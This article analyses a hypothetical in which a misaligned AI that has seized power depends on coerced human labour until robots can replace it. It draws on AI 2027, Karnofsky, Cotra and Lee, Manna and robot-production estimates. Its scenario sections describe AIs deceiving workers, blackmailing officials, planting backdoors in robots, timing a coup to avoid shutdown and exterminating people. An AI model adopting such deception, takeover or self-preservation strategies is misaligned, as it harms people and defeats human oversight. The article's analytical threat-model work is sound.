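# Forced human labour under a misaligned AI before robots can replace it

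## The scenario and why it depends on robots

Forced human labour under a misaligned AI is a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system has taken power from people and compels them to do the physical work that keeps it running. An AI might plan, persuade and write software better than any person and still be unable to replace a failed transformer or mine ore. Until robots could do those jobs, it would need people to do them. The scenario therefore depends largely on timing, because the AI would have to gain control before robots could replace human workers.

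A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An *AI takeover* is an event in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. Neither definition specifies what happens to people afterwards. A *physical actuator* is anything that carries out physical work on instruction, whether a robot, a machine or a human body. Human bodies count because an AI without robots could still replace a turbine bearing by getting a person to follow its instructions.

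In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee pictured people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thought this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Such *AI-directed labour* need not involve a takeover. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect it in an ordinary economy, where workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones and receive advice in real time. They reason that it could come early because people can already do the physical work, so only AI's cognitive abilities need to advance.

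### What counts as forced labour

The standard definition comes from the International Labour Organization's *Forced Labour Convention*, a 1930 treaty that defines forced labour as work that people have not volunteered for and do "under the menace of any penalty".

The ILO's *Hard to see, harder to count* (2024), a handbook for survey researchers, sets out the tests for forced labour. Work is involuntary when the worker has not given free and informed consent. Coercion is whatever stops the worker from refusing or leaving, and can include threats to relatives or colleagues. A job taken willingly can become forced labour if the employer later uses threats to keep the worker there. So nobody can identify forced labour by observation alone. A technician in a headset, changing filters in a data centre on an AI's instructions, might be a well-paid contractor or a captive.

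The convention exempts five kinds of compulsory work: military service, the normal civic duties of citizens in a fully self-governing country, convict labour under public control, work in emergencies, and minor communal services. An AI that had seized power could hardly invoke civic duty, because the population would no longer govern itself. The emergency exemption is less clear-cut, because hospitals and water pumps rely on the same power grid as data centres, and an AI could present almost any repair to it as urgent. The drafters wrote for governments, chiefs and private companies, but their definition does not depend on who exacts the labour. Among the ILO handbook's categories, an AI ruler would fit best under state-imposed forced labour, which extends to organisations with authority similar to a state's.

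### Why thinking work may come first

In this scenario, an AI outthinks people but cannot yet replace their physical labour. Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons to expect such a gap. Developers can run millions of copies of a capable AI system once they have trained it, but a company that perfected a humanoid robot would still need years to build millions of them. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. The underlying technologies improve at different speeds too. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about two years for computing power per dollar, a year or less for the efficiency of AI algorithms, and perhaps one to four years for robots. These estimates come from a rough research note, and the robot figure is the least certain of the three.

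The other reason is a lack of data. Companies trained language models on text that people had already written, but no comparable stock of data exists for handling objects. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a proposal for a robot-learning system, points out that evidence of contact, failure and recovery does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortfall by converting the words and images used to train large vision-language models into hours, which came to something like 100,000 years' worth.

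Robot datasets are tiny by comparison. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of real manipulation, a little over eleven years of round-the-clock recording, which people captured with portable devices and no robot. Generalist AI has reported over 270,000 hours, or about thirty-one years, though the review *Physical AI* (2026) warns that this figure comes from a company blog without peer review. Even the larger collection is about three thousand times smaller than Goldberg's estimate, which agrees with the "several orders of magnitude" in *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026). The comparison is crude because a year of reading differs from a year of grasping, and because robot developers usually start from a model that has already learned from web images and video, so they may need far less physical data than the ratio implies.

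Goldberg argues in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that robots need not wait for 100,000 years of data. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among leading roboticists over whether engineering or more data is the way forward.

Damon Binder (2026) poses a stronger challenge in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to run machinery, and that hardware is no obstacle. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks. But Binder starts his projection from almost no autonomous robots, and he thinks the build-out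 could plausibly draw more human workers into factories temporarily. On his view, the gap before robots could replace people would be short, and people would be working throughout it.

How long an AI would need human labour depends on whether robots lack good brains or good bodies, and Cotra and Lee disagree about this. Cotra leans towards brains. If she is right, a sufficiently capable AI could take control of the robots that factories were already making, and the only question would be how many it needed. Lee puts more weight on bodies. The human hand is full of touch sensors, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is a poor substitute for a human body that can work for decades. If he is right, an AI could be far better than people at planning and still need their labour for a long time.

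### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a milestone for when an AI could do without people. A self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. According to Cotra, the AIs would have to maintain the power supply and buildings just to avoid shutting down. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch chips and build new power stations. The machines for this work would also need to be in place already. If people still built and repaired power plants by hand, an AI that could in principle run robots there might have none to run. Cotra also allows for a route through tiny self-replicating devices instead of robots like today's.

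In another essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three thresholds on the way to full automation, using farming as an example. If nobody could do farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would sit in the fields, output would fall by 100 per cent and everyone would starve, just as people would have a thousand years ago. Removing the machines instead would cut yields by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other.

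To state her thresholds in symbols, let *Y* be a sector's output with both people and AI at work, *M* its output with no people, and *H* its output with no AI.

- *Adequacy* is the first point at which *M* is greater than zero. Machines limp along by themselves, though removing people would still be catastrophic for output.
- *Parity* is the first point at which *M* is greater than *H*, so that losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people.
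- *Supremacy* is the first point at which *M* is greater than *Y*. People now get in the way, and output rises when they leave.

Chess has reached supremacy. A human who defers to the computer on every move can still draw against it, but contributes nothing. Farming has not reached adequacy despite its machinery, because *M* is still zero.

Cotra applies the scale to two sectors, AI research and AI production. Production includes chips, chip factories, their equipment makers, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She judges that research is already very close to adequacy. She expects production to reach it later, because AI must first spread to enough places and someone must manufacture enough actuators.

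The *dependence period* is the time between an AI takeover and the arrival of self-sufficient AI. It begins wherever on the production scale the takeover happens and ends at adequacy or slightly beyond, since machines that produce less than wears out would be running down. An AI that took over after adequacy would have no dependence period.

Human labour would remain useful to an AI after the AI stopped needing it. Just past adequacy, an AI could survive without people but would lose most of its output, and people would still add something until supremacy. The motive to put people to work could therefore outlast the dependence period, perhaps by years.

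### Three neighbouring scenarios

Each of the following resembles forced labour under a misaligned AI and differs from it on one decisive point.

An AI could hire people who are free to refuse. They might wear the same headsets and do the same jobs as forced labourers, but without the menace of a penalty their work would not count as forced labour under the ILO's test, however common it became.

A human ruler could also use AI to compel labour. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes AI-enabled autocracy among the challenges of rapid AI progress. Such a regime could treat workers as harshly as a misaligned AI would, but its goals would be those of a person, who needs food and medicine and may care what others think of them. Binder has a related worry about the period after full automation, when a government that no longer depends on its citizens as taxpayers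 or soldiers could safely ignore them.

Finally, a misaligned AI might cooperate while its owners built robots for their own profit, and seize power only when it no longer needed people. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, allows for such a delay. According to 80,000 Hours, it places AGI in 2027 and the takeover by 2030. An AI that waited would not need forced human labour, because people would already have built its robots for wages.

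### What has to be true

Forced labour during the dependence period requires four conditions.

1. The takeover comes before self-sufficiency. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could hold firm control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. An AI might move early if it expected its developers to retrain it or a rival system to overtake it. Much depends on when self-sufficiency arrives, which Cotra thinks more likely than not within ten years and Lee thinks has less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within twenty.

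2. The AI values continued production. One whose aim was complete within a month, or whose goals did not require it to last, would have little use for miners. But the condition asks for less than it may seem to, because even an AI that only wanted to keep running would need spare parts and electricity.

3. Enough people survive. An AI that killed everyone too soon would bring about its own end. "Enough" also means the right people in the right places. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee points out that if a product needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He adds that chip factories run on tacit knowledge, the skill that workers have but nobody has written down, and that restarting them with new staff might take decades. Cotra replies that AI could learn much of this through training and trial and error.

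4. Compulsion beats the alternatives. An AI might instead pay people, persuade them or deceive them about whom they were working for. Lee doubts that people would put up with taking orders through an earpiece, and refusal on a large scale is one of the things that could make force attractive.

The scenario is at most as likely as the least likely of these conditions. The conditions are not independent, though. Evidence that an AI values production is also some evidence that it would keep people alive, since it would have a reason to.

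No misaligned AI has ever forced people to work, and no AI has ever governed a population, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of written scenarios, estimates of how fast factories could build robots, economic models of coercion, observations of and experiments on software that already directs or pressures people, and the history of forced labour imposed by humans.

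## What written scenarios and AI researchers say about human workers

Writers imagined people doing physical work for a machine long before anyone estimated how many robots an AI would need. In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), a burger chain has a computer program run its restaurants. The program works for the chain's owners and nobody loses control of it, so the story is about how people use AI. But Brain described in more detail how an AI would direct human workers than later writers did in their stories of AI takeover.

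### Manna and the headset

The program, Manna, runs on an ordinary PC in a North Carolina restaurant. It predicts when the bins will fill and the toilets will need cleaning, using data from the cash registers, the time clock and buttons that customers press when something is wrong. Employees wear headsets, through which a synthetic voice gives them one small step at a time, such as putting out the wet-floor cone, propping the door open or fetching the mop. The worker says "OK" and hears the next step. Manna cannot see, so it sends a second employee to check the first one's cleaning. Worker performance nearly doubles, and the chain dismisses more than 3,000 of its better-paid staff, mostly managers. The narrator, who is fifteen, finds the job easier than before. His father is appalled and tells him, "You are the eyes and hands for this robot."

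In Brain's story, people obey the software at first because obeying is easy, but each new version puts more pressure on them. Manna gains the power to fire people and starts timing them against industry averages. A worker who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a job that should take 3 minutes 30 is told at once, and anyone who is consistently slow is fired. Employers share performance records, so no other business that uses Manna will hire a fired worker. By this stage the software manages about half of all American workers. Those in headsets earn the minimum wage. They are free to quit, but their only alternatives are another Manna employer at the same wage or no income.

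Manna also staggers breaks and plans routes through the store so that colleagues never meet. One employee guesses that this is because conversation wastes time, but the routing would also make a strike very hard to organise. The security guards who escort a fired employee to his car wear headsets too. A ruler like Manna would not need robot police as long as human guards took orders this way.

Whether this is forced labour is arguable. If the threat of dismissal counted as a penalty, nearly every job would qualify as forced labour. A blacklist comes closer to a penalty because it also bars the worker from jobs with every other employer.

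The workers' usefulness ends abruptly. In the third chapter, Brain explains that robot legs, hands and planning software had been ready for a decade and that only vision was missing. When a chip company starts selling a vision module for $8,000, hundreds of manufacturers show prototype robots within a year. Within two years the burger chain is testing a restaurant without human staff on the site of the original trial, and Manna gives the robots the instructions it used to give people. Brain in effect took Cotra's side of her later argument with Lee, since his robots' bodies are ready before their brains are. He also noticed that once software has broken every job into spoken steps for people, much of the work of writing instructions for machines is done.

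### Would an AI need people at all?

Some optimists about AI have argued that it will always need something from humans and will therefore look after them. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. In more recent versions, a superintelligence keeps humans because it wants to study its own origins, or as a backup who would eventually build new machines if all the existing ones vanished. All these arguments require humans to have something the AI cannot replace, which is a much stronger claim than the economist's point that trade with people might still be worthwhile.

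The main objection is that the scenario seems contradictory. An AI efficient enough to subjugate humanity should also be able to build robots that do more work with the energy that goes into feeding people.

This objection is strong against the idea that the AI would need human workers permanently, but much weaker against the idea that it would need them temporarily. It compares the cost of running a robot with the cost of running a person, which assumes that both are already available. At the time of a takeover there might be billions of people and very few capable robots, so the AI would use people while it built the robots it preferred. Needing people would not make the AI kind to them, since employers can treat workers appallingly even when they depend on them.

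### How an AI without a body could get things built

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks whether AIs without bodies could overthrow humanity, assuming for the sake of argument that they have roughly human ability and cooperate to do it.

He first estimates how many copies of the AI could run at once. He supposes that training the first such AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training would then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the AI could instead use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year. These copies would have no bodies, but they would equal perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population in number.

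Karnofsky's AIs get round this by recruiting humans. The AIs might deceive, manipulate or blackmail people, or promise to treat them well after the AIs win. The recruits rent servers and acquire property, and because the property officially belongs to people, the authorities would find the danger hard to detect. Some recruits might then manufacture large numbers of robots with back doors that would let the AIs take control later. Karnofsky says these manufacturers could be willing allies or have no idea what they were helping to do.

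Most of this labour comes before the takeover and does not require many people. Setting up a defensible base takes far fewer workers than maintaining the whole chain of AI production. Karnofsky warns that humanity could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", but he does not say what AIs would use enslaved people for. He focuses on whether AIs could win, and an AI that won this way would still have to keep power stations running immediately afterwards.

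Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the essay with him, describes a more openly threatening takeover in the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). The AIs in his scenario threaten mutual destruction with bioweapons, seize physical infrastructure through cyberattacks and offer technology to countries that collaborate. They direct both the threats and the offers at governments. A government that gave in might then use its ordinary laws and police to compel its own citizens to work, and the workers might never hear from the AI.

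### A takeover that pays its builders

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows human workers from hiring to extinction. In the "race" ending, one of two, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI system despite signs that it is misaligned, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. That system secretly designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for its predecessor.

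In the scenario "AI 2027", senior officials are coming to rely on Agent-5 for advice by December 2027. "AI 2027" describes this as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but because people could probably still shut it down, it works through lobbying and office politics instead.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's own AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones, areas with little regulation where AI plans production. Enormous salaries and shares in the companies attract many people who have lost their jobs. Agent-5 speaks to them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and has to direct every detail of the construction because its designs are generations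 ahead of anything a builder would recognise. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

These workers know that an AI is giving the instructions, but they do not know its goals, so their consent is hardly informed under the ILO's test for forced labour. The work still does not meet that test, because nobody threatens them or stops them from leaving.

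In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs arrange in 2029 for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both. By the end of that year people realise that they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell to the robot economy, while everyone else either keeps a job for show or lives on a very generous basic income. Consensus-1 could destroy humanity but waits, because waiting improves its odds. In 2030 the factories run out of room and expand around human settlements for about three months. Consensus-1 then decides that people are in the way and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors. According to the scenario's short summary, the AI releases the bioweapon once it has enough robots.

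How long the AI needs human labour after the takeover in this story depends on which event counts as the takeover. The story uses that word in its heading for 2030, when the robots can already manage alone, which would make the dependence period zero. But humans have lost effective control by the start of 2028 and are not obsolete until late 2029. Measured from the loss of control, the dependence period lasts at most about two years, and it could be shorter, since the robots might be good enough to manage alone well before people are obsolete.

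Kokotajlo does not seem to regard human builders as essential. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing her interview with him for 80,000 Hours, first describes superintelligences controlling today's best robots from a data centre. She then mentions unskilled people following instructions on their phones as a possible intermediate step. If that worked, an AI would not need many experienced builders, because it could guide unskilled recruits through the work.

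### "Human meat robots"

Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known recent remarks on the subject on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, though they were not describing a takeover. Bricken brought up Moravec's paradox, the observation that arithmetic is easy for machines while things any child can do, such as opening a door, are hard. He said that if AI came to do everything except physical work, people might become "human meat robots", wearing AirPods and glasses while a "robot overlord" watched through cameras, told them what to do and drew a box around the object they were supposed to pick up.

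Douglas added that he was not necessarily claiming that AIs would want this. His point was about prices. If AIs do the programming, the most valuable thing left for people to do is to be "amazing robots". He also thought Moravec's paradox was "a little bit fake". He blamed the lag in robotics mainly on a shortage of physical data, and thought the field would be on track to advance as fast as software engineering if somebody had recorded the daily movements of a reasonable fraction of humanity. He therefore expected the period to last about a decade, and thought it would be a bad one because people would lose their jobs before robots could make goods and buildings abundant.

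Dwarkesh Patel, the host, disagreed about the average person. He thought wages might rise, because human labour would complement something enormously valuable. His argument works well for people who already do physical jobs, but office workers displaced by AI would compete for those jobs. In *AI 2027*, construction is so frantic that employers have to offer huge salaries anyway. In *Manna*, there is always another unemployed person ready to put on the headset, and pay falls to the legal minimum.

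Some of this was lost in press coverage. Al-Sibai's article, *Anthropic Researchers Warn That Humans Could End Up Being "Meat Robots"*, quoted Douglas's caveat but treated it as a defence of the technology, and left out Patel's reply about wages. Douglas had also predicted a "drop-in white collar worker", meaning an AI that could step into an office job. The article reported this as a "drop in white collar workers", which suggests a fall in their number. The two men were making an informed guess about which human skills would keep their value longest, which has little bearing on whether an AI in power would use force.

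Brain and Douglas both make a rough guess that people would do headset work for about ten years before robots take over. Neither calculated the figure, and the match is a coincidence.

| Account | Who does the physical work | Do they know whom they serve? | Why they comply | When the need for them ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Low-paid staff, and later some professionals | Yes, their employer's software | Convenience, then fear of dismissal and blacklisting | When cheap machine vision arrives |
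| Cold Takes | A limited number of recruits | Some do and some do not | Deceit, promises, blackmail | Left open |
| *AI 2027* | Displaced workers in special economic zones | They know it is an AI but not what it wants | Very high pay and shares | Late 2029, with extinction in mid-2030 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | People who have lost office jobs | Yes | It is the best-paid work left | After about a decade |

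### What a story can establish

A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent. That is useful here because an AI that took power without robots might wreck the economy that kept it running. In *AI 2027*, the AI avoids this by taking control without announcing it, leaving the human economy working, and paying people to build their replacements. Anyone who thinks this is impossible can point to the step that fails. Lee, for instance, would presumably object to the dates.

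Kokotajlo and colleagues had this sort of criticism in mind. They write that much of the project's value would have been lost if they had simply asserted that a superior intelligence would find some way to win. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story period by period until it reached an ending, then discarded it and wrote another the same way. One of them had published a similar scenario in 2021, which got many things wrong but correctly anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

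None of this shows how likely the story is. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. At 80 per cent per step, it is about 11 per cent. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. AI 2027 compares its task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and says AI progress during 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than it describes.

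An outcome can be likely even if one scenario leading to it is unlikely, because many other scenarios may also lead to it. Estimating the outcome's probability would require weighing all of them, including those nobody found interesting enough to write up.

These accounts are also less independent than their number suggests. Kokotajlo led *AI 2027*, gave the interview to Rodriguez, and contributed to an earlier set of slower takeover stories on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander later rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style. Their agreement that an AI might direct human builders for a while is therefore closer to one opinion than to three. In the earlier stories, however, Alexander left open whether workers would be fired en masse or be in greater demand because somebody had to carry out the AIs' ideas physically.

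Alexander makes a fair point that events can sound like science fiction and still happen, so the only useful test of these scenarios is whether each step is plausible.

### Why the AIs in these stories rarely use open force

None of these accounts shows people forced to work under armed guard. *Manna* comes closest, but its workers are threatened with poverty, and the beneficiaries are human shareholders.

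An AI has a good strategic reason to avoid force while it depends on human labour. It is most vulnerable to human sabotage when it most needs workers, and an open threat would alert millions of people to the danger while they could still cut the power. Agent-5 delays its coup for this reason. Alexander expects a similar phase in which humans could do enough damage that fighting them would not be worthwhile for the AIs, and he expects it to end as the AIs' advantage grows.

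Paying workers would also cost a deceitful AI very little. The builders in the special economic zones receive salaries and shares, but by mid-2030 they are dead and the shares are worthless. Agent-5 only has to keep its promises until the robots are ready, whereas a human employer who hired on those terms would have to keep paying or face a court.

When the AIs use threats, they target a few powerful individuals. Agent-5 might blackmail a stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. Karnofsky imagines threats against political leaders and the heads of AI companies. An AI might keep a threat against one minister secret, but it could hardly hide one against a million construction workers.

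But the choice of pay over force is partly a matter of storytelling. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they avoided claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, because such claims make readers sceptical and because they were not sure it was true. They instead gave Agent-5 the methods of a very good corporate lobbyist. Taking a well-paid job is also a familiar step, so writers have good reason to use it when they want to convince doubtful readers.

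*AI 2027* also depends on a short schedule, in which the deception has to last about two years after humans lose control. If, for illustration, the workers had a 10 per cent chance of finding out each year, the chance of exposure would be 19 per cent over two years and 88 per cent over twenty. If Lee is right that robots will take decades, an AI that took power early would have to deceive the workers for decades or find some other way to keep them working.

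Exposing a misaligned AI might not be enough to make people stop working with it. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks evidence of misalignment to the *New York Times* in October 2027. The public is furious, but a committee votes six to four to carry on. This happens before the special economic zones exist, and the workers there never learn what they are building for. If they learned and walked out before robots could replace them, the AI would have to choose between forcing them back and letting its factories stop. None of these accounts explores this possibility, although it is where forced labour looks most likely.

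## How long human workers would be needed

Whether an AI could go on deceiving its workers depends on how long it would need them. That period depends on how many people do work the AI cannot do without, how quickly factories can make robots, and how much of a person's work each robot can do. The estimates of all three are rough, but they are good enough to show where the main uncertainty lies.

### How many people keep AI running

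Nobody has counted the human workers a misaligned AI would need. In a 2026 debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guessed tens of millions. She wanted somebody to map the whole chain of AI production and record what people and machines do at each step, so that researchers could watch the number fall. Clara Collier, who moderated, found it hard to see how anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A miner needs food, boots and a doctor, and the people who provide these arguably belong in the total.

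Thirty million, a cautious reading of "tens of millions", is under 1 per cent of the world's workers. An AI that only wanted to survive might need fewer, since the production chain would only have to keep running, even if more slowly than it does now.

Cotra asked whether the number of workers needed could fall to thousands. She pictured millions of robots doing nearly everything and a few people handling the remaining tasks, as in today's most automated factories, where people still pick things up and put them down. Lee thought more would be needed, because jobs such as felling trees, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawling through tight spaces to connect it are scattered across the world. A robot might do 99 per cent of such a job and still need a person on the spot for the rest. He did not know whether millions or hundreds of millions of workers would be needed.

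The number of workers an AI needs affects how it might get the work done. Cotra pointed out that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. A few compounds could hold 3,000 captives, but controlling thirty million workers spread over every continent would take something like a government.

The number of workers needed might not fall steadily as robots improved. Binder considers an economy in which machines do 19 tasks out of 20. He argues that the workers freed from those 19 could all move to the last one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. He offers this as a reason to expect fast growth, and it is a good one, but it also implies that an AI could expand production enormously and still depend on humans. At constant output, automating 19 tasks in 20 would cut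 30 million jobs to 1.5 million. If the AI used its robots to expand production twentyfold, it would need all 30 million people again. Binder expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If they had not, an AI trying to grow quickly would keep more people at work than one trying only to survive.

### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within 10 years, and in her January essay she called 5 to 10 years plausible. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never arrives. These forecasts are for when an AI could stop relying on human workers, so how long it would need them also depends on when it takes power. If it took power in 2031, it would need them for about five years using Cotra's ten years, and about 45 using Lee's median.

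Cotra and Lee disagree partly about when a trend has begun. Cotra asked Lee to imagine that everyone agreed robot bodies were as good as human ones and that output was doubling every year, and whether one should then extrapolate, as people do for solar panels. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production has taken off, but he expected 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. Six years earlier, he had written that Starship's wheeled food-delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He blamed the work of making them reliable, the people needed to maintain them, and thin profit margins.

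A takeover would remove some of these obstacles, though not unreliable machinery. A ruling AI would not need sidewalk robots to turn a profit or have to wait for regulators, who Lee thinks are also slowing the spread of driverless taxis.

Repair matters because the number of working robots is roughly annual output multiplied by how long each robot lasts. Suppose factories made 10 million robots a year and nobody could repair them. At any time, 50 million would be working if each lasted five years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week. Lee conceded that an AI that needed just a thousand robots could keep replacing them as they broke down each week. His objection depends on his belief that the AI would need tens of millions.

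According to UDN's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*, a news report from November 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH advertises a factory robot that works for up to eight hours at a time, changes batteries in 30 seconds and has detachable arms that cut repair time by 76 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show how often the robot breaks.

Lee thinks picking something up without crushing it is much harder for a robot than dancing, but he concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. An AI with human workers could have them fit the knobs.

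Tacit knowledge is harder to design around. Lee's example was Taiwan's chip industry, where thousands of people each know something very specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from going wrong. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese report on robots in factories, describes experienced chemical plant workers who can tell at once what a given level of vibration or noise means. It also mentions nuts that are slightly out of specification, which a good mechanic tightens by adjusting the angle by hand.

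Cotra expects the profit motive to push companies to train AI on whatever chip technicians know, because demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Lee is sceptical because he expects chip factories to have automated most routine tasks already, leaving people to fix the machines, which is work that nobody has written down.

That argument is about whether machines could restart production after the people had gone. A misaligned AI that kept its workers would have an easier problem, because it could watch and record them through the same cameras it used to direct them. Tacit knowledge would then be a reason to keep technicians alive until the AI had learned it, which would give technicians who understood this a reason to teach slowly.

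### How fast factories can make robots

Even if AI could control a robot as well as a person controls their own body, somebody would still have to build the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, which do real work, takes about eight years to double.

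Wartime production offers evidence of how a sudden rise in demand could affect growth. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it. Soviet tank production grew 1.32-fold a year before mobilisation and 1.91-fold after. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Money could not remove every delay. Despite heavy American spending, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

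New factories are the first source of delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a factory in China would take 6 to 9 months if money were not a constraint. Western countries usually need two years or more, though they could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would require around 40,000 construction workers, and running the lines would then require 40,000 to 120,000 people.

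Those numbers are small compared with tens of millions, though they leave out the suppliers. An AI in this position would need most of its workers to keep mines, power stations and chip factories running while a much smaller group built the robots.

Among components, the tightest constraint is the reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate needs six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, with none left for other customers. They think output could rise 10 to 30 times if demand surged, because reducers do not require clean rooms or chip-like precision. The dexterous hands that concern Lee would also make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in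 each hand, and if the rest of the industry copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They regard 1.5 to 3 million as clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million as plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. Market forecasters, who assume no such surge, expect far fewer. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, and Fortune (2026) reported a forecast by the research firm Omdia that annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s.

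Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything, and they mostly set aside robots that help to build robots. Relaxing either assumption would speed up robot production. But robots can't help much until there are many capable ones, so the estimate should be most reliable for the first two or three years. It also depends on a working economy in which Chinese suppliers, factories and customers trade freely, which a violent takeover might destroy.

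### What the robots of late 2026 can do

Output has kept growing since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same figure as Epoch for that year, though Omdia counted about 13,000. Counterpoint Research (2026) projected more than 50,000 for 2026. According to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), Counterpoint had counted over 38,000 by the end of September. A rise from 16,000 to 50,000 in a year would mean doubling about every seven months.

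Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure of 22,000, another firm's figure of 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone had shipped over 30,000. Few of these robots replace human workers. Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13 per cent of first-half shipments and warehousing and logistics at 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots in total. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

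How much a factory robot achieves depends heavily on the task:

- Loading bearing parts at a Chinese car supplier takes a Kuavo humanoid 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The robots succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, but they ran for only about 1,000 hours in a year. Even if each robot logged that many, it stood idle for almost nine-tenths of the time.
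- In garment factories, a humanoid from the sewing-technology company Aitu works at 20 to 30 per cent of human efficiency, its chief executive told 潮新闻.
- Tapping holes in seat-belt parts takes a robot as little as 12.9 seconds, against 18 for a worker, as Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reported.

The robot beat the human at one repetitive job at a fixed station. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids perform individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. City News Service reported that humanoids will probably be unable to do welding, painting and wiring assembly in car factories for at least eight more years.

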